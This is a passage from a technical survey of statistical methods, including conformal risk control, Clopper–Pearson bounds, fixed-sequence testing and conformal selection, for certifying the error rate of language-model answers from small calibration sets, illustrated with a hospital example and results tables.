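Gu and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set, using another small model on the same kind of problem. With 50 calibration problems, the joint error averaged 9.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points across 20 random splits of the data. The beta law predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points for 50 cases, close to the observed 4.0. With 500 problems, the joint error averaged 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The extra 450 labels made the error rate more predictable but hardly changed the answer rate, which was 77%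 with 50 problems and 80% with 500.

Sample size matters more when the problems are hard and the target is strict. Gu and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult competition mathematics with a 5% target.

| Calibration problems | Mean answer rate | Mean joint error | Splits above the target | Splits in which the system refused everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
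| 20 | 22% | 2.7% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 33% | 3.8% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.2% | 40% | 15% |
| 200 | 45% | 4.6% | 45% | 0% |

Fifteen problems are below the minimum of 19, so the system refuses everything. Twenty are enough in principle, but the rule then permits no mistakes. If all 16 chains agree on a wrong answer to any of the twenty problems, that answer gets the highest possible score, and no threshold below that score is acceptable. The share of splits with error above the target rises with the sample size, because fewer splits end in total refusal and the mean error moves closer to 5%.

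Even with a large calibration set, unanimous mistakes can make the system refuse every problem. A stronger model with 14 billion parameters gave a unanimous answer that the automatic grader marked wrong on 35 of 1,300 competition problems. With a 2% target and 200 calibration problems, the system refused everything in 90% of the splits. Gu and colleagues checked the 35 answers and found that at least 24 were correct. The grader had rejected them because their form differed from the reference answer's, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25.

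In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the conformal error level for each question and decides whether the model should give one answer, several possible answers or none. They report that the policy kept coverage at 90% and detected hallucinations better than a fixed level did. But the policy needs its own training data, and a hospital with sixty labels needs all of them to set one threshold.

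## Limiting the error rate among the answers given

A nurse who reads an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. This probability is called the selective error. Conformal risk control can't limit it directly, because raising the threshold sometimes increases it. Most methods instead take one threshold at a time, count the wrong answers above it and calculate how high the true selective error could plausibly be.

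### An upper limit for a single threshold

The threshold in this calculation must be chosen without looking at the calibration labels. The hospital can do this by running its scoring program on thousands of old, unlabelled questions from the log. Suppose it uses those scores to set three thresholds at which about 40%, 50% and 60% of questions would be answered. It then labels its sixty cases, and the thresholds happen to equal the scores of the highest-, second-highest- and third-highest-scoring bad cases.

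Let $m$ be the number of calibration cases above one of these thresholds and $e$ the number of those that are bad. Each of the $m$ cases is an independent draw from the cases the system would answer, so the number of bad ones is binomial, with the true selective error as its probability. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which dates from 1934, is the error rate $b$ at which a count of $e$ or fewer would have a probability of exactly δ:

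$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

The limit falls below the true error rate only when the calibration sample contains so few errors that the probability of seeing that few or fewer was under δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws.

If none of the $m$ answers is wrong, only the first term remains, and

$$b=1-\delta^{1/m}.$$

If 25 answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 11.3%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $3/m$ for $m$ error-free answers, which comes to 12% here.

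| Threshold meant to answer about | Cases answered | Bad cases among them | Observed selective error | Upper limit, one threshold | Upper limit, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 0 | 0% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| 60% | 36 | 2 | 5.6% | 16.5% | 21.4% |

The fifth column applies if the hospital committed itself to that one threshold beforehand. The last column applies if it chose among five.

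The minimum sample sizes are the same as for tolerance limits, but they refer to answers instead of bad cases. A 20% target needs 14 answers without an error, and a 10% target needs 29, so the hospital's 25 are too few for a 10% limit. A target above 25% would be pointless, because the system would probably meet it by answering everything.

Some methods replace the exact limit with Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simpler formula. For 25 answers without an error, it gives a limit of 24.5%, more than twice the exact one, so it is a poor choice for small samples.

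### Searching for a threshold costs confidence

The hospital would rather try several thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions. But each check has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that should fail, so the chance of passing at least one such threshold can exceed 5% when the hospital checks several.

Suppose the score is worthless and just over 20% of questions are bad, so every threshold has a selective error just over the 20% target. The hospital labels sixty cases and checks each possible threshold at 95% confidence. At least one threshold passes if the 14 highest-scoring cases include no bad ones, the top 22 include at most one, the top 30 include at most two, and so on. This happens in 12.5% of calibration draws. Because every threshold breaks the limit, the procedure fails in all of those draws, which is two and a half times the 5% that δ allows.

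The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the candidates. With five candidates, each check has a 1% chance of failing, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The hospital can then pick whichever passing threshold it likes. The price is a higher limit, because each check now needs 99% confidence. For 25 answers without an error it rises from 11.3% to

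$$1-0.01^{1/25}\approx 16.8\%.$$

The operator can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled data and checking it once on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes both approaches. With a few dozen cases, splitting the data is usually worse. If the hospital reserves half of its sixty cases for the check, about 12 of those will score above the strictest threshold, and even with no errors the limit is 22.1%. When there are no errors, halving the data raises the limit about as much as correcting for 20 candidate thresholds at a δ of 5%.

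*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to reduce the number of checks. It sorts the calibration cases by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit is within the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. The search takes about $\log_2 n$ steps for $n$ cases, so δ is divided by that number instead of by $n$. For sixty cases it makes six checks, and the hospital's upper limit rises from 11.3% to 17.4%. The proof treats each threshold tested as if it were fixed, although the labels affect which ones are tested, so the guarantee is better justified for a list of thresholds written down beforehand.

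Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 calibration images, enough that the correction hardly matters. On a standard set of small photographs, with a 1% error target and 99.9% confidence, their classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Learn-then-Test, which Rava and Gang compared with their own method, also suits this kind of search. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start from the hypothesis that a candidate threshold has an error rate above α. For the selective error, they calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly α:

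$$p=\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the threshold meets the target. Requiring $p\le\delta$ is the same as requiring the Clopper–Pearson limit to be at most $\alpha$.

For a 20% target, the hospital's three thresholds have $p$-values of 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.6%. Suppose the hospital also listed two lower thresholds, and both failed because they let through too many bad cases. With five thresholds, the Bonferroni correction requires each $p$-value to be at most 1%. The second of the original three is then the lowest threshold that passes, and the system answers 31 of the sixty cases.

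Fixed-sequence testing does better. The operator writes down an order for the candidates, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each in turn at the full δ, stopping at the first failure. The procedure returns the last threshold that passed. All three of the hospital's thresholds have $p$-values below 5%, so the system answers 36 cases with the same guarantee.

No correction is necessary because the procedure can make a mistake only if it passes the first threshold in the order whose true error rate is above α. It must pass that threshold before it can return it or any later one. The threshold's place in the order doesn't depend on the calibration labels, so the chance of passing it is at most δ. The argument doesn't require the error rate to rise or fall steadily with the threshold.

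The search can fail if it starts at too strict a threshold. If the hospital had begun with a threshold at which the system answered only 12 of the sixty cases, the $p$-value would have been at least $0.8^{12}$, or 6.9%, even with no errors. The search would have stopped there, and the system would have refused every case. In their example, Angelopoulos and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images and ignored any threshold with fewer than 25 of them above it. They also allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

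Two recent methods for language models build on these ideas, but both descriptions could mislead anyone who implements them. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues give a formula that returns a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold pass at the full δ. Taken literally, the formula would almost never return anything, because the search begins with a single answer, whose upper limit at 95% confidence is 95% even if the answer is right. They also describe the method as taking the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the target, and say this needs no correction because the error rate usually rises as the threshold is loosened. The worthless score above is a counterexample, because its error rate never falls as the threshold loosens, yet this search still fails in 12.5% of draws.

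*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a similar method called CIC. Its theorem is sound because it divides δ among thresholds listed in advance. But the printed algorithm checks every calibration score at the full δ, the search that failed in 12.5% of draws, so implementations should follow the theorem instead.

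COIN's average results on test data were good. With a 15% target, one model kept 85% of its correct answers to common-sense questions, 36 percentage points more than with a rival method based on conformal selection. In another comparison, using Hoeffding's inequality kept 92% of the correct answers, while using the exact limit kept only 79%, which is odd because the exact limit never requires a stricter threshold. The scoring probably explains this, since Wang and colleagues counted a run as keeping nothing if its test error exceeded the target, which rewards extra caution.

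Other methods guarantee the selective error only on average. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called LEC, which permits lower thresholds than COIN. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LEC and shows that small inaccuracies matter more when a system answers fewer questions. If the average that the method controls exceeds its target by β, the limit on the selective error rises by β divided by the answer rate. For a hospital whose system answers 42% of questions, an excess of one percentage point raises the limit by 2.4 points.

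### How often a small sample yields a certificate

Balaji measured how often these procedures return a threshold when labels are scarce. Seven open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered grade-school mathematics problems. For each model, Balaji trained several scores on 30% of the problems, calibrated them on 40% and tested them on the rest. Balaji used 1,000 random splits of the data for each combination of model and score.

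The standard certificate in these experiments used the Clopper–Pearson limit with δ at 10%, divided among up to 20 candidates. Each candidate was a number of top-scoring cases fixed in advance, such as the top 30. With α also at 10%, each check needs 99.5% confidence, and the smallest number of error-free answers that can pass is

$$\frac{\ln(0.1/20)}{\ln(1-0.1)}\approx 50.3,\quad\text{rounded up to }51.$$

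A single threshold fixed in advance would need only 22 error-free answers. At a 5% target, the standard certificate needs 104 error-free answers, and four of the seven calibration sets each had fewer examples than that in total. Errors greatly increase the number of answers needed. If 5% of the answers above the threshold are wrong, a 10% target takes about 195 answers.

Certifying an error rate no higher than a model's own takes more error-free answers when the model is accurate. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of the problems wrong, so it needed 58 error-free answers from its 74 calibration problems. None of its roughly seven mistakes could be among the top 58.

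Balaji set each target relative to the model's own error rate. A target equal to that rate is very lenient, because the system could meet it by answering everything. Meeting a target of three quarters of that rate requires a score that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones at least somewhat. The table gives the results for the best score, which comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

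| Model | Calibration problems | Model's own error rate | Certificates issued, target equal to own rate | Certificates issued, target at three quarters | Mean answer rate, target at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 96% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 93% | 62% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 54% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
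| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71 | 22% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 39% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The mean answer rate counts draws without a certificate as zero, so it doesn't show how much the outcomes varied between draws. With the lenient target, the procedure either refused every problem or answered a large share of them. With the stricter target, it produced a certificate in at most 10% of draws for 15 of the 21 pairings of a score with a model (three scores, seven models).

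Balaji tried two alternatives to the Clopper–Pearson limit, and neither raised the answer rate for any of the 21 combinations. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of bound. Across the seven models, the answer rate rose more clearly with the score's AUC (the chance that a random good answer scores higher than a random bad one) than with the model's accuracy, though seven models are too few to confirm this.

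Dividing δ among 20 candidates lowered the answer rate. When Balaji instead tested every size at the full δ, beginning with the first that passed, the mean answer rate with the lenient target rose from 21% to 43%. There is no proof that this search limits the error rate, because its starting point depends on the data.

### Starting the search where it can succeed

Balaji's remedy is to start fixed-sequence testing at a better threshold. The candidate thresholds are the scores that separate the top 2% of training problems, the top 4% and so on. The search skips any threshold that would probably have too few calibration cases above it to pass the test. It then loosens the threshold one step at a time, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The earlier proof applies because the thresholds, their order and the starting point are all fixed before anyone uses the calibration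 data.

Starting exactly at the minimum number of answers is a mistake, because a single error there ends the search. With the lenient target, that version had a mean answer rate of 13%, below the standard certificate's 21%. Balaji therefore used simulation to choose a starting point between 1 and 4 times the minimum. The simulation used only the calibration set's size and the error rate and AUC found in training. If its assumptions about the scores are wrong, the system may answer less often than it could have, but the guarantee still holds.

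With the target at three quarters of the model's own error rate, the new search raised the mean answer rate over the 21 combinations from the standard certificate's 0.05 to 0.16, and the share of draws that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%. The answer rate was higher for every combination. Cutting the standard certificate's candidates from 20 to 5 raised its mean answer rate only to 0.07, and testing only the new search's starting threshold gave 0.10, so both the starting threshold and the subsequent search contribute to the improvement.

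An answer rate of 0.16 is still low, and more labels help only if the score is good. In a simulation of a model that gets 16% of problems wrong, about 200 labelled problems were enough for a score with an AUC of 0.76 to produce a certificate in most draws, and about 500 were enough for the system to answer half of the problems. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 labels were not enough for the system to answer half.

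The same simulation can estimate the chance of a certificate before anyone pays for labels. The estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average, but they ranked the combinations fairly well. A hospital with an estimate of 5% would do better to improve its score first.

### When an issued certificate is wrong

The chance that an issued certificate is wrong is at most δ divided by the chance of issuing one. The proof is short. A system that refuses everything can't miss its target, so every miss requires a certificate, and

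$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{issued})=\frac{P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{issued})}\le\frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

If answering everything exceeds the target error rate, a procedure can reach this limit by ignoring the data, answering everything in a fraction δ of draws and refusing everything in the rest.

Balaji's simulations drew scores from two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so Balaji could calculate the true error rate above any threshold. Each setting had 20,000 calibration draws, with δ at 10%. These are five of the eight settings for the standard certificate.

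| Own error rate | AUC | Calibration cases | Target | Certificates issued | Misses, all draws | Misses, issued certificates | Median overshoot, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 9% | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 2% | 0.3% | 15% | 12% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 52% | 12% |
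| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69% | 11% |

The share of misses over all draws is nearly the same in every row, but when certificates are rarer, a larger share of them are wrong. When the score is too weak for the target, a threshold passes only if the calibration set is, by chance, unusually favorable, and such a set also makes the threshold look better than it is.

The median overshoot in the last row means a true error rate of about 12.2% instead of 11%, which many operators could accept. In one in ten of that row's failures, the true error rate was at least 23% above the target. In another setting, not shown in the table, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws. Both were wrong, with true error rates 54% and 63% above the target.

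Balaji's improved search missed in at most 5.5% of all draws. In the settings where it issued certificates in at least 40% of draws, 6% to 11% of those certificates were wrong. In the first row's setting, about 6% of its certificates were wrong, compared with 0.3% for the standard certificate. The improved search answers more because it uses more of the failure allowance, so an operator who adopts it should choose δ expecting misses to happen at that rate.

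### Selecting from a batch of new cases

Conformal selection limits the selective error without looking for a fixed threshold. Jin and Candès (2022) developed it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as choosing which molecules to test from a large library. The method selects which cases to accept from a whole batch, so the decision on each case depends on the others. It would suit a hospital that answers a queue of questions overnight, but not a nurse who needs an immediate answer at the bedside.

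Jin and Candès show why an ordinary conformal guarantee does not limit the error rate among selected cases. In a library where only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV, they built prediction sets that contained the true label 90% of the time and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. The 90% rate held across all molecules, but most of the errors were among the few selected.

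Their method first gives each new case a $p$-value. In the version they recommend for yes-or-no labels, with $n$ calibration cases, this is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration cases with a higher score}}{n+1}.$$

A low $p$-value means few bad cases scored as high as the new case. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $p$-values of the $M$ new cases from lowest to highest. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest $p$-value is at most $\alpha k/M$, and accepts the $k$ cases with the lowest $p$-values. If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the average share of bad cases among those accepted is at most $\alpha$.

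The $p$-values can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so the procedure can accept $k$ cases only if

$$k\ge\frac{M}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

If too few cases have low $p$-values, the procedure accepts none. With the hospital's sixty labels, a batch of 100 questions and a 10% target, it accepts either no questions or at least 17. If the batch resembles the calibration set, about 60 questions score above the third-highest bad case. Their $p$-values are at most 3/61, or 4.9%, which is below the 6% limit for accepting 60 questions, so the system answers at least those 60.

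Balaji used a stricter version that compares each new case only with the $n_0$ bad calibration cases and divides by $n_0+1$, so the minimum selection depends on the number of bad cases. With 25 of them and a 10% target, the procedure must accept either at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing. The hospital has 15, so at least 63 of 100 questions would need the lowest possible $p$-value before the procedure could accept any. Only about 42 would have it, so the procedure would accept none.

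In Balaji's experiments with the lenient target, this version accepted nothing in 74% of draws on average. A typical calibration set for Qwen3-8B contained between six and seven wrong answers, so the method had to accept at least 79 problems to accept any, but the test set had only 55. The method usually worked only for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which supplied about 108 wrong answers. It works less well for better models because they make fewer errors to calibrate on and need a tighter target to improve on their own error rate.

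Much of this difficulty comes from the choice of divisor. When bad cases are compared only with bad cases, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds the average error to α times the share of bad cases in the batch. For the hospital, that would be about 2.5% rather than the 10% it wanted. Dividing by all 75 instead would cut the minimum for Qwen3-8B from 79 problems to about 8. An operator with few bad cases should therefore use the version from Jin and Candès.

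That version also needs enough calibration cases overall. Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, applied it to gene editing, where a molecule called a guide directs the cut and may also cause cuts elsewhere in the genome. The standard public data set covers only ten guides. With at most seven of them for calibration, no $p$-value can be below 12.5%, so the method cannot accept any guide at a 10% target. Even at 20%, it accepted nothing in over 96% of the data splits. A laboratory would need 19,999 tested guides to be able to accept a single guide from a pool of 2,000 at a 10% target.

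They also compared conformal selection with a threshold tuned on the calibration data, using simulated data sets based on the real ones. The tuned threshold exceeded the target error rate in 37% to 47% of splits, but it accepted about twice as many guides. When they adjusted it to accept the same number as conformal selection, the two error rates were the same. The guarantee therefore reduced errors only by setting a more cautious threshold, which tuning by hand offers no principled way to find.

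Randomisation can remove the minimum on $k$. A case that outscores every bad calibration case gets a random $p$-value between 0 and $1/(n+1)$ instead of exactly $1/(n+1)$, so some $p$-values can be very small. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) proves that this keeps the average guarantee if each case has its own independent random number. The paper also shows that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest-scoring cases can break the guarantee. Randomisation sometimes selects cases when the ordinary method can't select any, but the paper concludes that it does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

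Conformal selection alone limits the share of bad cases in a selection only on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives high-confidence bounds on the actual share. These bounds hold for every cut-off on the $p$-values at once, so an operator can compare selections of different sizes before choosing one.

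## What to do with fewer examples than the minimum

The hospital has 15 bad cases, but it needs at least 29 to limit the type I error to 10% with 95% confidence. Without new assumptions about the scores, it has five choices.

| Choice | What the hospital can claim about the type I error | Cases answered, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | It is zero | 0 |
| Relax α | At most 18.1%, with 95% confidence | 25 |
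| Relax δ | At most 10%, with 79% confidence | 25 |
| Accept an average guarantee | At most 10% on average | 25 |
| Label more cases | At most 10%, with 95% confidence | Depends on the new scores |

The three middle rows use the same threshold, the highest bad score, and differ only in the claim. The hospital may pick its looser target after counting the bad cases, as long as nobody has looked at their scores.

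Finding 14 more bad cases would take about 56 more labelled questions, or 14 hours of the pharmacist's time. Like the other choices, this relies only on random sampling and a frozen score. For most operators, two days of labelling is probably better than relying on an assumption that nobody can check. The alternatives matter when bad cases are so rare, or labels so expensive, that collecting more is unrealistic.

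No calculation on the same 15 scores can avoid this choice. Suppose a procedure often returns a usable threshold, meaning one that lets the system answer something. Suppose also that the population gains a group of bad cases, just over 10% of the total, that score at the very top of the scale. About 20.6% of samples ($0.9^{15}$) contain none of this group, and on those samples the procedure behaves as it did before. Each time it returns a usable threshold on one of them, the system answers the whole group and breaks the limit. To keep these failures to 5% of all samples, the procedure can return a usable threshold for at most 24% of samples from the original population. An added assumption helps by ruling out such a group.

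### Assuming a bell curve

A common assumption is that the scores of bad cases follow a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ideal cut-off for a 10% target is then $\mu+1.28\sigma$. The hospital knows neither number, so it uses the sample mean $\bar x$ and sample standard deviation $s$ with a larger factor:

$$T=\bar x+k\,s.$$

The factor must be large enough for $T$ to reach the ideal cut-off in 95% of samples. Rearranging that condition gives

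$$k=\frac{t_{n-1,\,1-\delta}\big(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt n\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.28, and the numerator is a quantile of the noncentral $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a version of the $t$ distribution that is shifted because the target is a high quantile instead of the mean. The factor $k$ is 3.41 for five cases, 2.36 for ten, 2.07 for 15 and 1.78 for 30, and it approaches 1.28 as the sample grows. The method works with as few as two cases, but $k$ is then very large.

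Suppose the hospital's 15 bad scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the highest is 0.66. The normal tolerance limit is

$$0.40+2.07\times0.15\approx0.71.$$

If 21 of the 45 good cases score above the 0.71 threshold, the system answers those 21, compared with 25 if the threshold were the highest bad score. Answering four fewer cases lets the hospital claim a 10% limit with 95% confidence. But 0.71 is higher than every bad score in the sample, so the claim depends on the bell curve being accurate in a range where the hospital has no bad scores to check it against.

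The claim fails if the bad scores have a heavy upper tail. Suppose 88% of bad cases follow this bell curve, but in the other 12% the model confuses two drugs with similar names and gives a fluent answer that scores 0.95. A sample of 15 contains none of these mistakes in 15% of draws and exactly one in another 30%. The limit is typically about 0.71 with none and 0.86 with one, because a single mistake raises the mean and standard deviation only slightly. Both limits are below 0.95, so the system answers every drug-name mistake and the type I error is at least 12%. The threshold misses its target in more than 40% of draws, although the hospital allowed 5%. A threshold at the highest bad score would miss in only 15% of draws, which is within the 21% upper bound from the distribution-free calculation.

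A score that can't exceed 1 causes the opposite problem. If bad scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal cut-off would be 0.90. The standard deviation would be 0.29, so the normal limit would typically be about 1.10, and the system would refuse everything. The hospital could remove the upper bound by replacing each score $x$ with $\log(x/(1-x))$. This assumes that the transformed scores are normal, and it makes any score of exactly 1 infinite. The hospital must also choose the transformation before it sees the calibration scores.

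Fifteen scores are too few to confirm a bell curve, and if the sample contains no drug-name mistakes, no test on it can reveal them. Bad cases from an earlier version of the system can give some evidence about the shape of the distribution. With 29 bad cases from the current version, the hospital would no longer need to assume a bell curve.

### Using the good cases as well

*Neyman-Pearson classification* applies a similar idea to the features used to build a score. It was motivated by the lung-cancer data set, which has only about half the mesothelioma cases that the distribution-free method needs. The paper assumes the linear discriminant analysis model, in which the features of good and bad cases follow bell curves with different centres but the same spread and correlations. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the bad scores also follow a bell curve.

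The threshold is again a mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation. The method calculates an upper limit on the mean from held-out bad cases, using the ordinary $t$ distribution. Under the model, both classes have the same standard deviation, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the training cases of both. The good cases, which are usually more plentiful, therefore help set the threshold.

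The proof adds a small failure probability to δ and holds only when the training set exceeds a size that the theory doesn't specify. According to the paper, this requirement is impossible to check but safe to assume in many applications.

In this table, the allowance δ was 10% throughout, and each row covers 1,000 repetitions.

| Data | Target | Misses, distribution-free | Misses, parametric | False refusals, distribution-free | False refusals, parametric |
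|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 200 cases per class | 10% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| Simulated, 300 cases per class | 10% | 7.3% | 0% | 24.6% | 82.4% |
| Simulated, 400 cases per class | 20% | 7.9% | 0% | 33.2% | 74.8% |
| Breast cancer, 118 patients | 5% | Too few cases | 2.1% | Too few cases | 66.3% |
| Breast cancer, 118 patients | 10% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 51.5% |

The simulated data came from the assumed model, so the first three rows show the method's downside when the model is right. The limit on the spread becomes very loose when the score uses many features, so the system refuses most good cases. The paper recommends the distribution-free method whenever there are enough cases for it and the score depends on more than a few features.

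None of the simulations tested what happens when the model is wrong. The breast-cancer data come closest, since nobody knows whether gene activity in those patients fits the model's bell curves. The parametric threshold stayed within its allowance there, but each test set contained only about 25 patients from the class to protect, so the miss rates are rough. The drug-name example shows how badly a wrong model can perform.

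Both methods in the table hold back some bad cases from training to set the threshold. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, use every case for both purposes. They calculate how far the estimated cut-off is likely to fall from the ideal one under the same model, and add a margin for it. In a simulation with 50 cases per class, three features, a 5% target and a δ of 10%, the distribution-free method would have needed 45 of the 50 bad cases for the threshold, leaving five for training. The earlier parametric method refused 76% of good cases and the new one 45%. A rule based on the true curves would have refused about 33%. The guarantee is approximate, because the chance of a miss can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

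The hospital's score is already frozen, so splitting is not its problem, but it could still borrow the shared spread. With $n$ cases in total and $n_{\text{bad}}$ bad ones, the simplified formula from Wang and colleagues gives a factor of

$$k\approx z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{z_{1-\alpha}^2}{2n}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{bad}}}}.$$

For 60 cases with 15 bad, this factor is 1.75 instead of 2.07. An exact calculation gives about 1.79, so the approximation is slightly too lenient at this size. If the pooled standard deviation is also 0.15, the exact factor lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.67. This lower threshold depends on the hospital's assumption that good and bad scores are equally spread out. If the true standard deviation were 0.15 for bad scores but 0.10 for good ones, the pooled estimate would be too small, and the threshold would miss its target in almost 40% of draws.

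### What a prior adds

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the hospital believes about the error rate before it sees the data. Suppose the hospital fixed a threshold in advance, and none of the 15 bad cases scores above it. If the true type I error is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{15}$. To get the updated distribution, the hospital multiplies the prior by that chance and rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

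| Prior | 95% upper limit on the type I error |
|---|---|
| None (the Clopper–Pearson limit) | 18.1% |
| Uniform, every rate equally likely | 17.1% |
| Jeffreys, a standard default that favours rates near 0 and 1 | 11.8% |
| Beta(1, 14), with a mean of 6.7% | 9.8% |

Statisticians often call both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors uninformative, yet with only 15 cases the choice between them moves the limit by more than five percentage points. The last prior brings the hospital's limit below 10% because it has the same effect as 14 extra bad cases, all refused, which is exactly the number the hospital lacks. Before any data is collected, this prior already gives the threshold a 77% chance of meeting the target.

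The resulting 95% is correct on average over thresholds whose error rates vary as the prior describes. It doesn't protect a hospital whose threshold is worse than the prior suggests. If the true rate is just above 10%, all 15 bad cases will score below the threshold in almost 21% of draws, and the hospital will approve the threshold in each of those draws. A prior based on measured error rates from similar deployments would be much easier to defend than one chosen because it gives the desired answer.

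Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, avoid choosing a prior by taking the worst case over all of them. Give each calibration case a loss between 0 and a known maximum $B$ at some candidate threshold, and sort the $n$ losses from lowest to highest. Nobody knows which percentiles of the population these losses occupy. But the percentiles divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ gaps, and the joint distribution of the gap sizes $U_1,\dots,U_{n+1}$ is the same whatever the population (a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1). Assuming the highest possible loss within each gap gives an upper bound on the average loss:

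$$L^{+}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i\,\ell_{(i)}+U_{n+1}B.$$

The operator simulates the gaps many times and chooses the lowest threshold for which $L^{+}$ is at most α in at least 95% of the simulations. Requiring only the mean of $L^{+}$ to be at most α gives conformal risk control.

One test of the new rule used ten calibration cases, a target loss of 40%, and possible losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Over 10,000 trials, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% and the new rule in 0.11%. The new rule was allowed to exceed it in 5%, so it was far more conservative than necessary. Its average loss was 17.6%, less than half the target. In another test, with 1,000 calibration images, it exceeded the target in 5.11% of trials, close to the 5% allowed.

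This method doesn't lower the minimum for a type I limit. If no bad case gets through, every observed loss is zero, but the last gap is still assigned the full loss of 1. The chance that this gap is at most α is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$, so a 10% target with 95% confidence still needs 29 bad cases. The calculation is more useful when mistakes vary in severity, for example if the pharmacist rates the harm of each wrong answer from 0 to 1.

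A safer way to use prior knowledge is to put it into the score. Angelopoulos and Bates describe using a Bayesian model's predicted probabilities as the score, then calibrating the threshold with the usual conformal method. If the prior is poor, the system refuses more good cases, but the guarantee holds. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) shows how to do this efficiently without setting aside calibration data, and extends it to models of grouped data. The hospital would still need the same number of bad cases to reach a given target.

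### Borrowing from other tasks

An operator with few cases may have access to many from elsewhere. Suppose dozens of hospitals already use the same kind of system, each with hundreds of labelled bad cases, and a new hospital has 15. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that could use the other hospitals' data. Data from some of them would train the score and a second model, which uses a few of a hospital's scores to predict where its threshold should be. Data from the rest would be used to measure how wrong those predictions are.

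For each of these $l$ remaining hospitals, the second model sees 15 bad cases and predicts a threshold $T_i$. Let $c_i(\lambda)$ be the share of that hospital's other bad cases that score at or below $T_i+\lambda$. The correction is the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=1}^{l}c_i(\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The new hospital adds this correction to its own predicted threshold. This method also has a minimum, but of hospitals rather than cases. Even if every $c_i$ equals 1, the left-hand side is only $l/(l+1)$, so a 10% target requires at least nine hospitals for the correction, in addition to those used for training.

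Fisch and colleagues tested the method on prediction sets, where a smaller set is more useful. The ordinary conformal method they compared it with also used a score trained on the other tasks, so the new method's gain comes mostly from its better threshold.

| Task, with 16 examples per class | Required coverage | Average set size, ordinary conformal | Average set size, with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
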